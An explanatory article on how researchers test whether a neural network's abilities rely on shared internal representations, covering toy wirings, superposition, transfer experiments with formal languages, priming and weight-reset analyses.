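# Testing whether a neural network's abilities develop through shared internal representations

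## What counts as a shared representation

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the program does some task well. A single network usually ends up with many abilities. One language model can translate French and add numbers, and one image classifier can recognise dogs and lorries. Two abilities in the same network may rely on the same internal representation or on two unrelated ones. To find out which, researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology train a network on one task and measure how fast it then learns another, disable part of it and record which abilities get worse, or compare copies of the network saved during training. These tests can give conflicting results, partly because "shared" means something different in each.

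An ability here means reliable above-chance performance on a defined task, measured by a stated score. A representation is a pattern in the network's activity that carries information and that later computation uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about what a network represents on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder (a procedure for reading a value off the network's activity) does better than a guess made without looking inside. Near the top, an intervention on the pattern changes the network's behaviour by the expected route. Information that a decoder can find but the network never uses meets only the lowest standard, so it does not count as a representation that two abilities could share.

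### The parts of a network

A unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, whereas weights stay fixed after training. Units form layers, and each layer works on the activations of earlier ones.

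Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They contain layers of ordinary units, or neurons, and also attention heads. At each position in the text, a head copies information from selected earlier positions. Researchers often treat a whole head as one unit. They ablate, or disable, a unit by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. A checkpoint is a copy of the network that developers save during training.

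If a layer has two units, their activations on a given input, h₁ and h₂, are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The activations of a larger layer are a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units that carries one variable. For example, h₁ + h₂ is one direction and h₁ alone is another. A later layer reads a direction when its weights compute that combination. Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all activation patterns built from them. The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is 0 degrees when they share a direction and 90 degrees when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

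Networks often seem to store information in directions rather than in single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen", as if one direction represented gender. The paper calls such a property of the input a feature, and it describes the idea that features correspond to directions as a well-supported hypothesis that could fail in particular cases.

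### Four meanings of "shared"

In the loosest sense, two tasks share a representation if they use the same units. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues use this sense in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, which models human multitasking. Their example extends the Stroop test, in which people see a colour word in coloured ink and must either name the ink or read the word. Adding button presses as a second kind of response makes four tasks. In one wiring, naming the ink colour and pressing a button for it both use a single pool of hidden units (units between input and output) that represents the colour. In another, each task has its own pool. Sharing a pool makes learning faster but causes cross-talk when the network must do both tasks at once.

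In those diagrams, each pool of units carries one kind of information, so tasks that share units also share information. In a network that has learned its own wiring, two tasks can use the same units for different information. Two abilities should therefore count as sharing a representation only if both depend on the same direction and get the same variable from it.

Two tasks can also share a computation. This is different from sharing a direction, since two tasks can start from the same direction and use it quite differently, as naming a colour and pressing a button do. Conversely, a network might have one mechanism for adding numbers in digits and a separate one, identical in design, for adding numbers in words. Both would run the same algorithm on different machinery, so damage to one would leave the other working. Researchers usually study shared computation through circuits. A circuit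 is a small subgraph that suffices to reproduce the network's behaviour on a task when the rest of the network is disabled.

Finally, two abilities can share a learning history if both developed from the same earlier representation, whether or not they still use it.

### Two units, three wirings

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the first two meanings can differ. It has two linear hidden units and two tasks, A and B, each of which reads one direction. The factor 1/√2 below only keeps each direction at length one.

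In wiring 1, both tasks read (1,1)/√2, so both receive the same number s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2. This number might be an object's size, which A uses to sort objects and B uses to judge whether they fit in a box. In wiring 2, A reads (1,1)/√2 and B reads (1,−1)/√2. These directions are at right angles, so the network can deliver two unrelated numbers, a to task A and b to task B, by setting h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2. In wiring 3, A reads unit 1 and B reads unit 2, so h₁ = a and h₂ = b.

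Setting unit 1 to zero in wiring 2 leaves only h₂ = (a − b)/√2. Task A multiplies this by 1/√2 and gets (a − b)/2, while task B multiplies it by −1/√2 and gets (b − a)/2. The table shows the results for all three wirings, both for this intervention and for a different one that removes only the part of the activity along (1,1)/√2.

| | Unit 1 set to zero: A receives | Unit 1 set to zero: B receives | Direction (1,1)/√2 removed: A receives | Direction (1,1)/√2 removed: B receives |
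|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring 1 | s/2 | s/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiring 2 | a/2 − b/2 | b/2 − a/2 | 0 | b |
| Wiring 3 | 0 | b | a/2 − b/2 | b/2 − a/2 |

Ablating unit 1 halves both tasks' signals in wirings 1 and 2. In wiring 2, each task also picks up half of the other's signal with its sign reversed. In wiring 3, the ablation eliminates A and leaves B intact. An experimenter who records only the scores will see both abilities decline in wirings 1 and 2, even though the tasks share a variable only in wiring 1.

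The size of the damage does not help identify a shared representation either. If all the variables have mean zero and variance one, and a and b are independent, the mean squared error of each task after the ablation is 1/4 in wiring 1 and 1/2 in wiring 2. The error is therefore larger in the network that shares only its units. The reversed trace of b in A's output would identify wiring 2, but only to someone who already knew to vary b.

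Removing the direction (1,1)/√2 separates wirings 1 and 2, but it also makes wiring 3 look as entangled as wiring 2 did under unit ablation. How well an intervention on directions works therefore depends on which direction is chosen.

Wirings 2 and 3 are one network in two coordinate systems. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns wiring 2 into wiring 3, apart from which unit gets which task. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same is true of word embeddings in general. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically on every input, but its individual dimensions mean something entirely different. This equivalence fails where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, as it does on the neurons in a transformer's ordinary layers. Training somewhat favors features that line up with the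 unit axes there. It doesn't in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, so asking which unit holds a feature there is nearly meaningless.

Real tasks can have this geometry. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (Menghi, Kacar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people saw two pies, each with one to five of its six slices filled in red, and learned two prediction tasks in turn. Some tasks depended on the total number of red slices and others on the difference between the pies, which are the directions (1,1) and (1,−1) in the space of inputs. The team also trained neural networks on the same trials. Learning one sum task helped the networks with another sum task (and likewise for differences) when the first hidden layer had a single unit and the learning rule protected the weights that mattered for the earlier task.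 The benefit disappeared with two units, plausibly because the network could use the second unit to learn the same direction again. Two tasks may therefore depend on the same direction without the network forming a shared representation of it.

### More features than units

Wiring 2 has two features and two units, and the features' directions are at right angles. Large networks probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration of it. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from 80% of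 inputs), it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Variables interfere with each other when their directions are not orthogonal. If A's and B's variables have values a and b and lie along unit-length directions at an angle θ, reading along A's direction gives a + b·cos θ. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, where cos θ is −1/2. When only one feature is active, at strength t, the readouts of the other two are −t/2, which a ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is perfect. When all three are equally active, they cancel to exactly zero, so this case is indistinguishable downstream from no activity.

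The unavoidable overlap between features shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With d features of unit length in m dimensions, where d is greater than m, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions, that is about 0.03, an angle of roughly 88 degrees. Two directions being slightly off perpendicular is therefore no evidence of a shared representation, since some pairs must be when a layer has more features than dimensions. Each direction also typically draws on many units, so two unrelated abilities will routinely use the same ones.

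Two tasks can use the same direction but get different variables from it. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, a single unit encodes two independent on-off features as f₁ − f₂, so its activation is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is on. The principal angle is zero, even though there are two variables. If each feature is on 5% of the time, a pair of ReLUs recovers about 95% of the variance of each, failing only when both are on, while the best purely linear readout recovers half. Whether two tasks share a representation therefore depends on both the angle and the variable each task gets from the direction.

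### Sharing now and shared development

How a network reached its present state is a separate question, because different training histories can produce the same final weights. Two networks could both end up with wiring 1 and identical weights, even if one used a single direction for both tasks from the first steps of training and the other began with a separate direction for each task that later converged. Ablating the finished network cannot distinguish between these histories.

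Together, the two questions give four cases. Two are straightforward: the abilities developed through a shared representation and still use it, or they never shared one. Mistakes arise in the other two cases, where the answers to the two questions differ.

A representation that several abilities share early in training can later split into separate ones. Musslick and colleagues cite mathematical work in which simple networks learn broad distinctions first, separating plants from animals before they separate one kind of plant from another. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland wrote in 2004 of "waves of differentiation", a phrase that *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies to transformers.

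*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a more specific case, in which many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, while the output of function-vector heads encodes the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Heads do not change in the other direction. Tests on the finished model could find two specialised sets of heads and miss their common origin. The later role may not have needed the earlier one, however, as training may merely have reused heads that were already available. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), two heads first copy overlapping parts of the vocabulary, and in some set-ups they then divide the vocabulary between them.

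Representations that start out separate can also merge during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) studied checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, an open multilingual language model. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", and each language, the study ranked the model's neurons by how well their activations predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, the rankings for different languages had little in common. By step 400,000, any two languages shared about one sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept.

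The researchers then fixed the 500 neurons for a concept at the values typical of Spanish sentences containing it, and had the model write from an empty prompt. At step 10,000 the model mostly wrote Spanish text about that concept, and at step 400,000 it mostly wrote about it in English. This second experiment is stronger than the first because it intervenes on the neurons rather than only counting them.

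Still, five sixths of each list differ between the languages, and neither measurement can show whether two representations merged or a third, shared one replaced them. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024), which examines neurons for grammatical and other linguistic features in the same family of models, reports that the overlap tends to rise during training, but with severe drops, especially in the smaller models.

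### Where the question comes from

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth investigated whether practice at one mental task improves performance on others. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other areas, and found that most improved less on unfamiliar shapes than on familiar ones. They concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two have identical elements. One such element was the habit of correcting one's own errors, since a person who learns that his guesses run low can adjust for it with any shape. The theory didn't specify what an element is, and the four meanings of "shared" are in effect four possible definitions.

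Neuropsychologists later studied the question in patients with brain damage. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, the pattern is called a double dissociation, and many took it as evidence of separate mechanisms. The best-known dispute was over the English past tense. Some patients have more trouble with regular verbs (walk, walked) and others with irregular ones (go, went), which suggested one mechanism for rules and another for memorised words. David Rumelhart and McClelland had trained a single network on both kinds of verb in 1986, and Seidenberg and Plaut's *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* calls the controversy that followed "extraordinary even in the adversarial culture of modern science".

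Connectionists, who model the mind with such networks, replied that one integrated system can produce these dissociations, and *Commentary on Thomas* lists several models that do. One is from *Double dissociation without modularity*, in which Plaut (1995) damaged a network with no separate modules for concrete and abstract words and still obtained a double dissociation between them.

### Why correlated scores do not settle it

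Correlated performance is not enough to show that two abilities share a representation, because models that are good at one thing are nearly always good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares language models on eight benchmarks and finds correlations of 0.42 to 0.96 between pairs of benchmarks, with a mean of 0.82. On five benchmarks with complete data for 19 models, a single dimension accounts for 90% of the variance. Two earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

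But these correlations are measured across models, while a shared representation is inside a single model. If twenty networks all have wiring 3 and each is trained for a different length of time, the ones with more training will do better at both A and B. The correlation will be close to 1, even though the two tasks have nothing in common in any of the networks. Differences in model size and the amount of training data can have the same effect on a larger scale.

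Research on human intelligence faced the same difficulty, because people's scores on mental tests also correlate positively almost always. One explanation is a single general factor. Another is Godfrey Thomson's bonds model, summarised in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, in which each test draws on a sample of many small elements and scores correlate because the samples overlap. A third is mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow. The three explanations differ on what is shared and when, but the correlations fit all of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* concludes that choosing among them is not simple and that all three may play a part.

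Thorndike and Woodworth noted that two abilities may correlate because of inborn capacity, even if practice at one did not improve the other. But they took the absence of a correlation as good evidence that no such improvement had occurred. This inference is unsafe for networks too, because if every model in a sample scores close to 100% on task A, the scores vary too little to show a correlation with task B, even if each model uses the same internal direction for both tasks.

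## Training on one task, then another: measuring transfer

Transfer is the change that training on one task causes in later learning or performance on another. Thorndike and Woodworth tested for it in people by giving them practice at one task and then testing them on another. The same experiment works better on a neural network, because a researcher can start several copies from the same random weights and vary only what each copy learns first.

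### The design and its controls

To test whether task A transfers to task B, a researcher trains four networks of the same design:

- A, then B: the network trains on A for a fixed number of steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and continues on B.
- B only: the network trains on B from random weights.
- Unrelated task, then B: the network spends as many steps on an unrelated task as the A-then-B network spent on A.
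- Extra B, then B: the network spends those steps on more examples of B itself.

If the A-then-B network learns B faster than the B-only network, training on A helped, but this might be only because almost any training moves the weights away from their random starting values. The network trained on an unrelated task before B controls for this. The network given extra training on B shows whether training on A has any benefit beyond that of more training on B.

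The two tasks often have different inputs and outputs, such as brackets in one and English words in the other. The researcher may then have to replace the network's input and output layers between the two stages, and must do the same in the control with the unrelated task.

### What to measure

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes several measures of transfer for programs that learn from rewards, three of which apply to any network. One is the jumpstart, the network's score on B before any training on B. This score is informative only if the network can already give answers in B's format. A network with a new, random output layer will score at chance, whatever it learned from A.

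Another measure is the number of training steps saved in reaching a chosen score on task B, though the result depends on that score, which may be arbitrary. The last measure is the final score on B. It can be hard to tell when learning has finished, and two networks can reach the same final score after very different amounts of training. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together, because a method can do better than others on one measure and worse on another.

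The saving in steps can either include the steps used to train on A or leave them out. Let N₀ be the number of steps the B-only network needs to reach the chosen score. Let N_A be the number of steps the other network trains on A, and N_B the number it then needs on B to reach the same score.

Saving on B alone = 1 − N_B / N₀

Saving overall = 1 − (N_A + N_B) / N₀

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with N₀ = 10,000, N_A = 500 and N_B = 6,000. The saving on B alone is 40%, and the overall saving is 35%. If A had taken 5,000 steps instead, the saving on B would still be 40%, but the overall saving would be −10%.

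They also calculate an exchange rate, (N₀ − N_B) / N_A, which is 8 in their example, so each step on A replaces eight steps on B. The overall saving is positive whenever this rate is above 1. That saving matters to someone paying for the training, but the saving on B alone is more relevant to the question of shared representations, because a representation can take many steps to learn and still serve both tasks.

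### Why the two directions can differ

Transfer between two tasks can be larger in one direction than the other, even though the representation they share is the same in both directions. Suppose task A needs two variables, u and v, while task B needs only u. A network takes 3,000 steps to learn u, 5,000 to learn v, and another 1,000 per task to learn to compute answers from them, and it learns these things one at a time. From scratch, A takes 9,000 steps and B takes 4,000. After training on A, the network needs only 1,000 steps to learn B, a saving of 75%. After training on B, it still needs 6,000 steps to learn A, a saving of 33%.

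An asymmetry like this suggests that one task's requirements include the other's, but it could also have simpler causes. If a network learns B within a few steps from scratch, earlier training can't speed that up much. Training on one task may also push the weights into a state that is hard to leave.

Transfer is often asymmetric. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) made eight kinds of exercise, including definitions and multi-step reasoning questions, from the same 110 papers on motor control. They trained language models on mixtures of these and tested them on kinds left out of the mixture. For one large model, the effects in the two directions differed reliably in 14 of the 28 pairs, and in three pairs one direction helped while the other hurt. For another large model, the counts were 13 and four. Training on definitions, for example, raised accuracy on the multi-step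 questions by 5.3 percentage points, while training on multi-step questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

These figures come from training on mixtures of exercises, not from training on A and then on B. Each mixture had a fixed total of 6,000 examples, so adding one kind of exercise displaced others, and each effect is relative to that of an average kind of exercise. A negative figure may therefore simply mean that an exercise helped less than those it replaced.

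*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports a small-scale experiment in which even the sign of transfer changed with the number of candidate answers, K. In the "forward" task, a network memorises which B goes with each A. In the "backward" task, it gets B and a clue, and must pick the right A from K candidates. Learning the forward task first sped up the backward one by a factor of 1.31 when K was 36, but slowed it to 0.75 of its normal speed when K was 5. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact factors are unreliable. But the two tasks are related in the same way at both values of K, so the sign of transfer is a poor guide to whether they share anything.

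### Artificial languages with a frozen network

Many of the clearest transfer experiments use artificial languages as task A, because the researcher decides exactly what structure they contain. In a strict version of the test, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022, *Pretraining with Artificial Language*) trained small networks on an artificial language, then froze everything except the word embeddings, which they retrained for English. Since the frozen part cannot adapt to English, any benefit must come from computations it learned on the artificial language.

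Networks first trained on tokens drawn independently of each other did worse at English than networks with frozen random weights, especially the LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time). Context doesn't help predict such tokens, so the networks may learn to ignore it. Training on languages whose tokens came in matching pairs worked better, and nesting the pairs inside each other helped further. Training on Japanese or Spanish prepared the networks for English about as well as training on English itself.

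Ri and Tsuruoka found that in the networks trained on nested pairs, each token's output vector preserved information about its neighbours. They suggest that part of what transferred may have been a general way of combining each word with its context and position, which many tasks could use. The transfer therefore does not necessarily show that the networks had learned something about the hierarchical structure of sentences.

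### Brackets before English

Hu and colleagues first trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on one of four formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), then trained the whole network on about 665 million tokens of English web text. In three of the languages, the strings are made of brackets, and every opening bracket has a matching closing one. 1-Dyck has one kind of bracket, and k-Dyck has several, properly nested. k-Shuffle Dyck also has several, but pairs of different kinds may cross. In the fourth language, each string is a sequence followed by an exact copy of itself.

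They hypothesized that a useful language must meet two conditions: it has hierarchical structure, as English does, and a transformer can learn it in a way that still works on strings longer than those it was trained on. As a proxy for the second condition, they checked whether a program in C-RASP, a restricted programming language, can define the language. 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions, k-Dyck meets only the first, and the copying language meets neither.

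The table gives the loss on English (the model's average negative log-probability per token of unseen text) and the exchange rate between steps. For each formal language, it shows results at the training length that worked best. The controls lasted 500 steps.

| First stage | Example | Loss on English (lower is better) | English steps replaced by each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 | |
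| 1-Dyck | ((())) | 3.760 | 3.01 |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| Copying | 123123 | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Random integers | | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Random binary strings | | 3.810 | −6.60 |
| Extra English | | 3.754 | 6.65 |

Training first on any of the three bracket languages helped, but training first on copying or random strings did not, so earlier training is not always useful. The results support the hypothesis about hierarchy better than the one about C-RASP. k-Dyck, which C-RASP cannot define, led to almost the same final loss as k-Shuffle Dyck, though it worked best after about 1,000 steps rather than 500. The copying result doesn't show which property matters, because the copying language is neither hierarchical nor definable in C-RASP.

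In the control, each step of extra English replaced 6.65 steps of English, nearly as many as the best bracket language and well above the expected figure of about one. Hu and colleagues point out that this control differs from training for longer, because they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) gradually from a low value at the start of both stages. That gradual increase probably accounts for much of the saving. The losses for k-Shuffle Dyck and extra English differ by 0.013, which is less than the reported uncertainty of either figure.

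Other measurements give better evidence that training on brackets has a specific benefit. In one test, the model reads a passage containing the same list of words twice, and a good model should easily predict the second list. Loss on the second list was 3.297 after k-Shuffle Dyck, 3.354 after extra English and 3.393 with no first stage. These gaps are several times the uncertainty. The advantage was much smaller on a grammar test, where the model preferred the grammatical sentence in 71.8% of pairs after k-Shuffle Dyck and 71.0% in both other conditions.

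The team also generated data with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as k-Shuffle Dyck, but without its matching rule. All of these worked less well than k-Shuffle Dyck, although triples worked better than pairs, and pairs better than single tokens. So both the rule and simple local statistics contribute.

In a larger experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. A copy trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, a saving of 33%. The brackets made up about 0.03 billion of those tokens, so excluding them would hardly change the saving.

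### Do the same heads serve both tasks?

A faster start on English does not show that the network kept using what it had learned from brackets, so Hu and colleagues tested this on the smaller model. After the bracket stage, they searched for a half of the attention heads that could be disabled with the least damage to bracket prediction. They then restored the full network and trained it on English. Finally, they disabled the same half again, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured performance on English.

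The network with only its "bracket heads" did better at predicting English and judging grammar than networks with the same number of randomly chosen heads, and better than one with only the other heads. It did worse than the full network, so the other heads matter too. Keeping only the bracket heads hurt judgements about word forms more than those about syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that these heads mainly handle sentence structure. But the bracket stage had also improved judgements about word forms, so its benefits were not limited to the heads it had trained most.

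This result is stronger than transfer alone because it links the benefit of training on brackets to parts that the finished network still uses. However, it shows sharing only in the loosest sense, which is that both tasks use the same units. A head that matches brackets may do something quite different with English after training on half a billion more tokens.

### Logic before English

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal proofs instead of brackets. They collected 247 rules of inference, such as the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q". A program chained these rules into derivations, and a 254-million-parameter transformer learned to write the next step of each. After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, the team replaced the input and output layers with new random ones and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of English. Other copies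 started with brackets or with algorithmic tasks such as sorting, or skipped the first stage.

The size of the benefit depends greatly on the measure. By the end of training, the model trained first on logic had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text) only 1% lower than the model with no first stage, and level with the model trained first on brackets. On 17 simple tasks, including changing word forms and reading comprehension, the logic model averaged 87.4%, against 80.3% for brackets, 77.3% for no first stage and 76.8% for the algorithmic tasks. The algorithmic tasks serve as a control, since they are also symbolic and an equal amount of training on them gave no benefit here.

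Cheng and colleagues also report that the model reached 80% on these tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model without a first stage. The latter finished at 77.3%. If both figures refer to the same average, its score must have reached 80% and then fallen, so the estimated saving in tokens is not very precise.

Two features of the design are further reasons for caution. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which would exclude any task that only the ordinary model mastered. They also ran the full training only once per condition, so some of the gap may be due to luck. The result is promising evidence that training on logic prepares a network for some language tasks, but the experiment needs to be repeated.

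### Priming: a short version of the test

Full transfer experiments require training a network from the beginning. A version that needs much less computation starts with a trained language model, trains it briefly on one type of sentence, and measures how the probability it assigns to sentences of another type changes. The idea comes from psychological research on priming, in which people who have just encountered a grammatical construction tend to expect or reuse it.

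Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, applied it to 75 LSTM language models. They adapted each model to 20 sentences of one type, X, and tested it on 50 sentences of another type, Y, that had almost no content words in common with the first set. The raw effect is

A(Y | X) = surprisal of Y before adaptation − surprisal of Y after adaptation

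where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, averaged over the sentence. Sentences that were more surprising to begin with improved more, whatever the model had adapted to. The team therefore fitted a straight line relating the effect to the initial surprisal and subtracted the part that the line predicted.

Most of the sentences contained relative clauses, such as "that the teacher wrote" in "the song that the teacher wrote". Adapting to one type of relative clause helped most with new sentences of the same type. It also helped more with other types of relative clause than with sentences that used the same words but joined two verbs with "and". This looked like evidence for a representation shared across types of relative clause.

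The team's own control experiment weakened that conclusion. They repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, which had learned no grammar. The trained models distinguished members from non-members better than the untrained ones did for narrower groups of sentences with grammatical words in common, but no better for relative clauses as a whole. The untrained networks may have relied on the word "and", which appeared in all the comparison sentences and none of the others.

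Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, extended the objection by running the test on models that only count sequences of up to four words, and so cannot represent hierarchical syntax. They also adapted the original LSTMs to sentences with their words scrambled. In both cases, for six of the seven sentence types, adapting to one type helped more with that type than with others. The effects were smaller than in the original experiment, but Prasad and colleagues had not said how large an effect would need to be to count as evidence. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) later controlled for shared words and similar meanings, and most of the models tested still showed some priming for most constructions. The method can therefore detect something more abstract than vocabulary, provided that researchers compare the effect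 with the effect in simpler models.

Twenty sentences are unlikely to build a new representation, so priming mainly reflects shared representations already in the finished network. Full transfer, in which the network trains on A from the start, shows what can develop from A.

### What success and failure allow one to conclude

If training on A helps a network learn B more than training on an unrelated task does, the weights acquired something from A that makes B easier to learn. This may not be a representation, since a change in the overall scale of the weights can also speed up learning. The network also may not keep it, since it can lose the ability to do A entirely while learning B. Even when a representation is shown to have developed from A, the experimenter chose the order of training. Ordinary language models aren't trained on bracket-matching first, so Hu and colleagues' result shows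 that it can be a starting point for English syntax, but not that it usually is.

Failed transfer is even weaker evidence, because a network can have the representation that B needs and still show no benefit. In wiring 1 of the two-unit network described earlier, both tasks use the same number s. After training only on A, the hidden units already carry s, but the weights that should read it for B are still random, so B's initial score is at chance. A researcher can check for this by freezing the hidden layers, training a new readout for B and comparing it with a readout trained on a random network. The readout needs enough examples, and with a thousand units to combine, a few dozen may be too few to find the right direction.

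The first stage can also be too long. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of each helpful language rose to a peak and then declined with more training, so a team that tried only one long first stage could have underestimated or missed the transfer. The network may also have enough capacity to learn the same thing twice, as may have happened in Menghi and colleagues' experiment with the two pies.

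Finally, training on B can overwrite the useful representation before the network has learned to use it. A new output layer makes large errors at first, and correcting them changes the earlier layers too. Keeping those layers frozen until the output layer has settled reduces this risk. If transfer appears only with that precaution, the original failure came from the training procedure and is not evidence about whether the two tasks could share a representation.

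## Which weights carry the transfer, and what imitates it

Faster learning of task B after task A does not show which weights carried the benefit, or whether the benefit has anything to do with what the two tasks share. To find out, researchers train a network on A, reset some of its weights to the values they had before training, train it on B, and measure how much of the benefit is left:

Benefit retained = (score after the reset − score from scratch) / (score with all weights kept − score from scratch)

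A result of 100% means the benefit did not depend on the reset weights, and 0% means it disappeared without them. The result can exceed 100% if the reset weights were making B harder to learn. The formula also works for loss or training time, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

### Faster memorising with nothing to share

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, applied this test to tasks with no content in common. They gave each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10 one of ten labels at random, so a network could only memorise the labels. They then trained a network on one set of random labels and measured how quickly it memorised a second set, which could not be predicted from the first.

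Accuracy on the training photographs rose along an S-shaped curve from chance to nearly 100%, and the researchers used the point where the curve is steepest, t₀, as the learning time. After a warm-up of about five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), each further epoch on the old labels reduced t₀ for the new ones by about one epoch, as one would expect from extra training on the new labels themselves. Four different sets of random labels gave the same result. When the two stages used different halves of the photographs, each further epoch on the old labels reduced t₀ by slightly more than one epoch.

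The network might have learned something about images in general, since all photographs share features such as edges and smooth areas. Yu and Guth therefore replaced the photographs in the first stage with images in which every pixel had a random colour. A few epochs of training on these images reduced t₀ by more epochs than the training took. Longer training did not reduce t₀ further, and t₀ eventually rose a little.

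The benefit depended on a consistent task. When each photograph's label changed after every epoch, the network later memorised more slowly than one trained from scratch. But when the researchers drew new random-pixel images for every epoch, some of the benefit remained, even though accuracy in the first stage never rose above chance. A network can therefore gain something useful for task B without learning task A.

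### Size and structure

The network had six convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and a last layer that turned their output into scores for the ten labels. It also had batch-normalisation parameters, which adjust the size and offset of each unit's activations. After the first stage, Yu and Guth kept one of these three types of weight at a time and reset the other two. Keeping only the normalisation parameters preserved little of the benefit. Keeping only the last layer or only the convolutional layers preserved a substantial part of it.

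Over 45 epochs, the overall size of the last layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) grew by a factor of 23.7, compared with 1.14 for the convolutional layers. The researchers then divided all the weights in the trained last layer by a single number, which restored the layer's original size and preserved the ratios between its weights. This entirely removed the benefit carried by the layer, so the benefit had come only from the size of the weights.

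Larger weights can speed up learning. If the last layer computes its outputs as Wh from the activations h, the correction sent back to the earlier layers is Wᵀe, where e is the output error. Multiplying W by 24 multiplies this correction by 24 for the same error, so the earlier layers change faster at a fixed learning rate.

Rescaling the convolutional weights made almost no difference when the first stage used random labels. When the first stage used random pixels, rescaling weakened the benefit but did not remove it. To find the source of the remaining benefit, Yu and Guth split each layer's weight matrix, with one row per unit and one column per input, into three factors, W = USVᵀ. V contains directions in the layer's input, S gives how strongly the layer responds to each direction, and U distributes the responses over the units.

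Keeping S and V preserves the covariance matrix WᵀW/n, where n is the number of units. This retained some of the benefit, provided that the researchers realigned each layer with the changed output of the layer before it. Keeping only U retained none. Early in pretraining, the covariance alone worked better than the full convolutional weights, but its benefit levelled off after about ten epochs while that of the full weights kept growing, so covariance explains only part of the benefit.

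Transfer that survives the rescaling test is therefore not enough to show a shared representation. The convolutional layers carried structure from one task to the other, but there was no variable that both tasks needed. A researcher who saw the same pattern between brackets and English might easily mistake it for shared grammar. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one small network and one set of photographs, and it concerns only how fast the network memorises, not how well it performs on new examples.

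### Earlier experiments on images

Older work had already shown parts of this pattern on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer network on half of the classes. They copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Copying one or two layers barely affected accuracy, but copying four or more clearly reduced it, as if the higher layers were useful only for the original classes.

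A control experiment showed that this was only part of the reason. The team copied layers from a network trained on the second half of the classes and retrained the rest on those same classes. Accuracy still fell, especially with four or five copied layers. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and that the new upper layers could not relearn this fit. The lost fit caused most of the drop in accuracy when they copied three to five layers, and specialisation caused most of it with six or seven.

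This makes a reset test hard to interpret when resetting a component removes the benefit. The component may have contained what task B needs, or the remaining weights may have been useful only in combination with it.

When all the layers continued to learn, networks with layers copied from the other classes were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on the target classes. They were also 1.4% more accurate than networks trained for just as long on the target classes alone, so longer training does not explain the gain.

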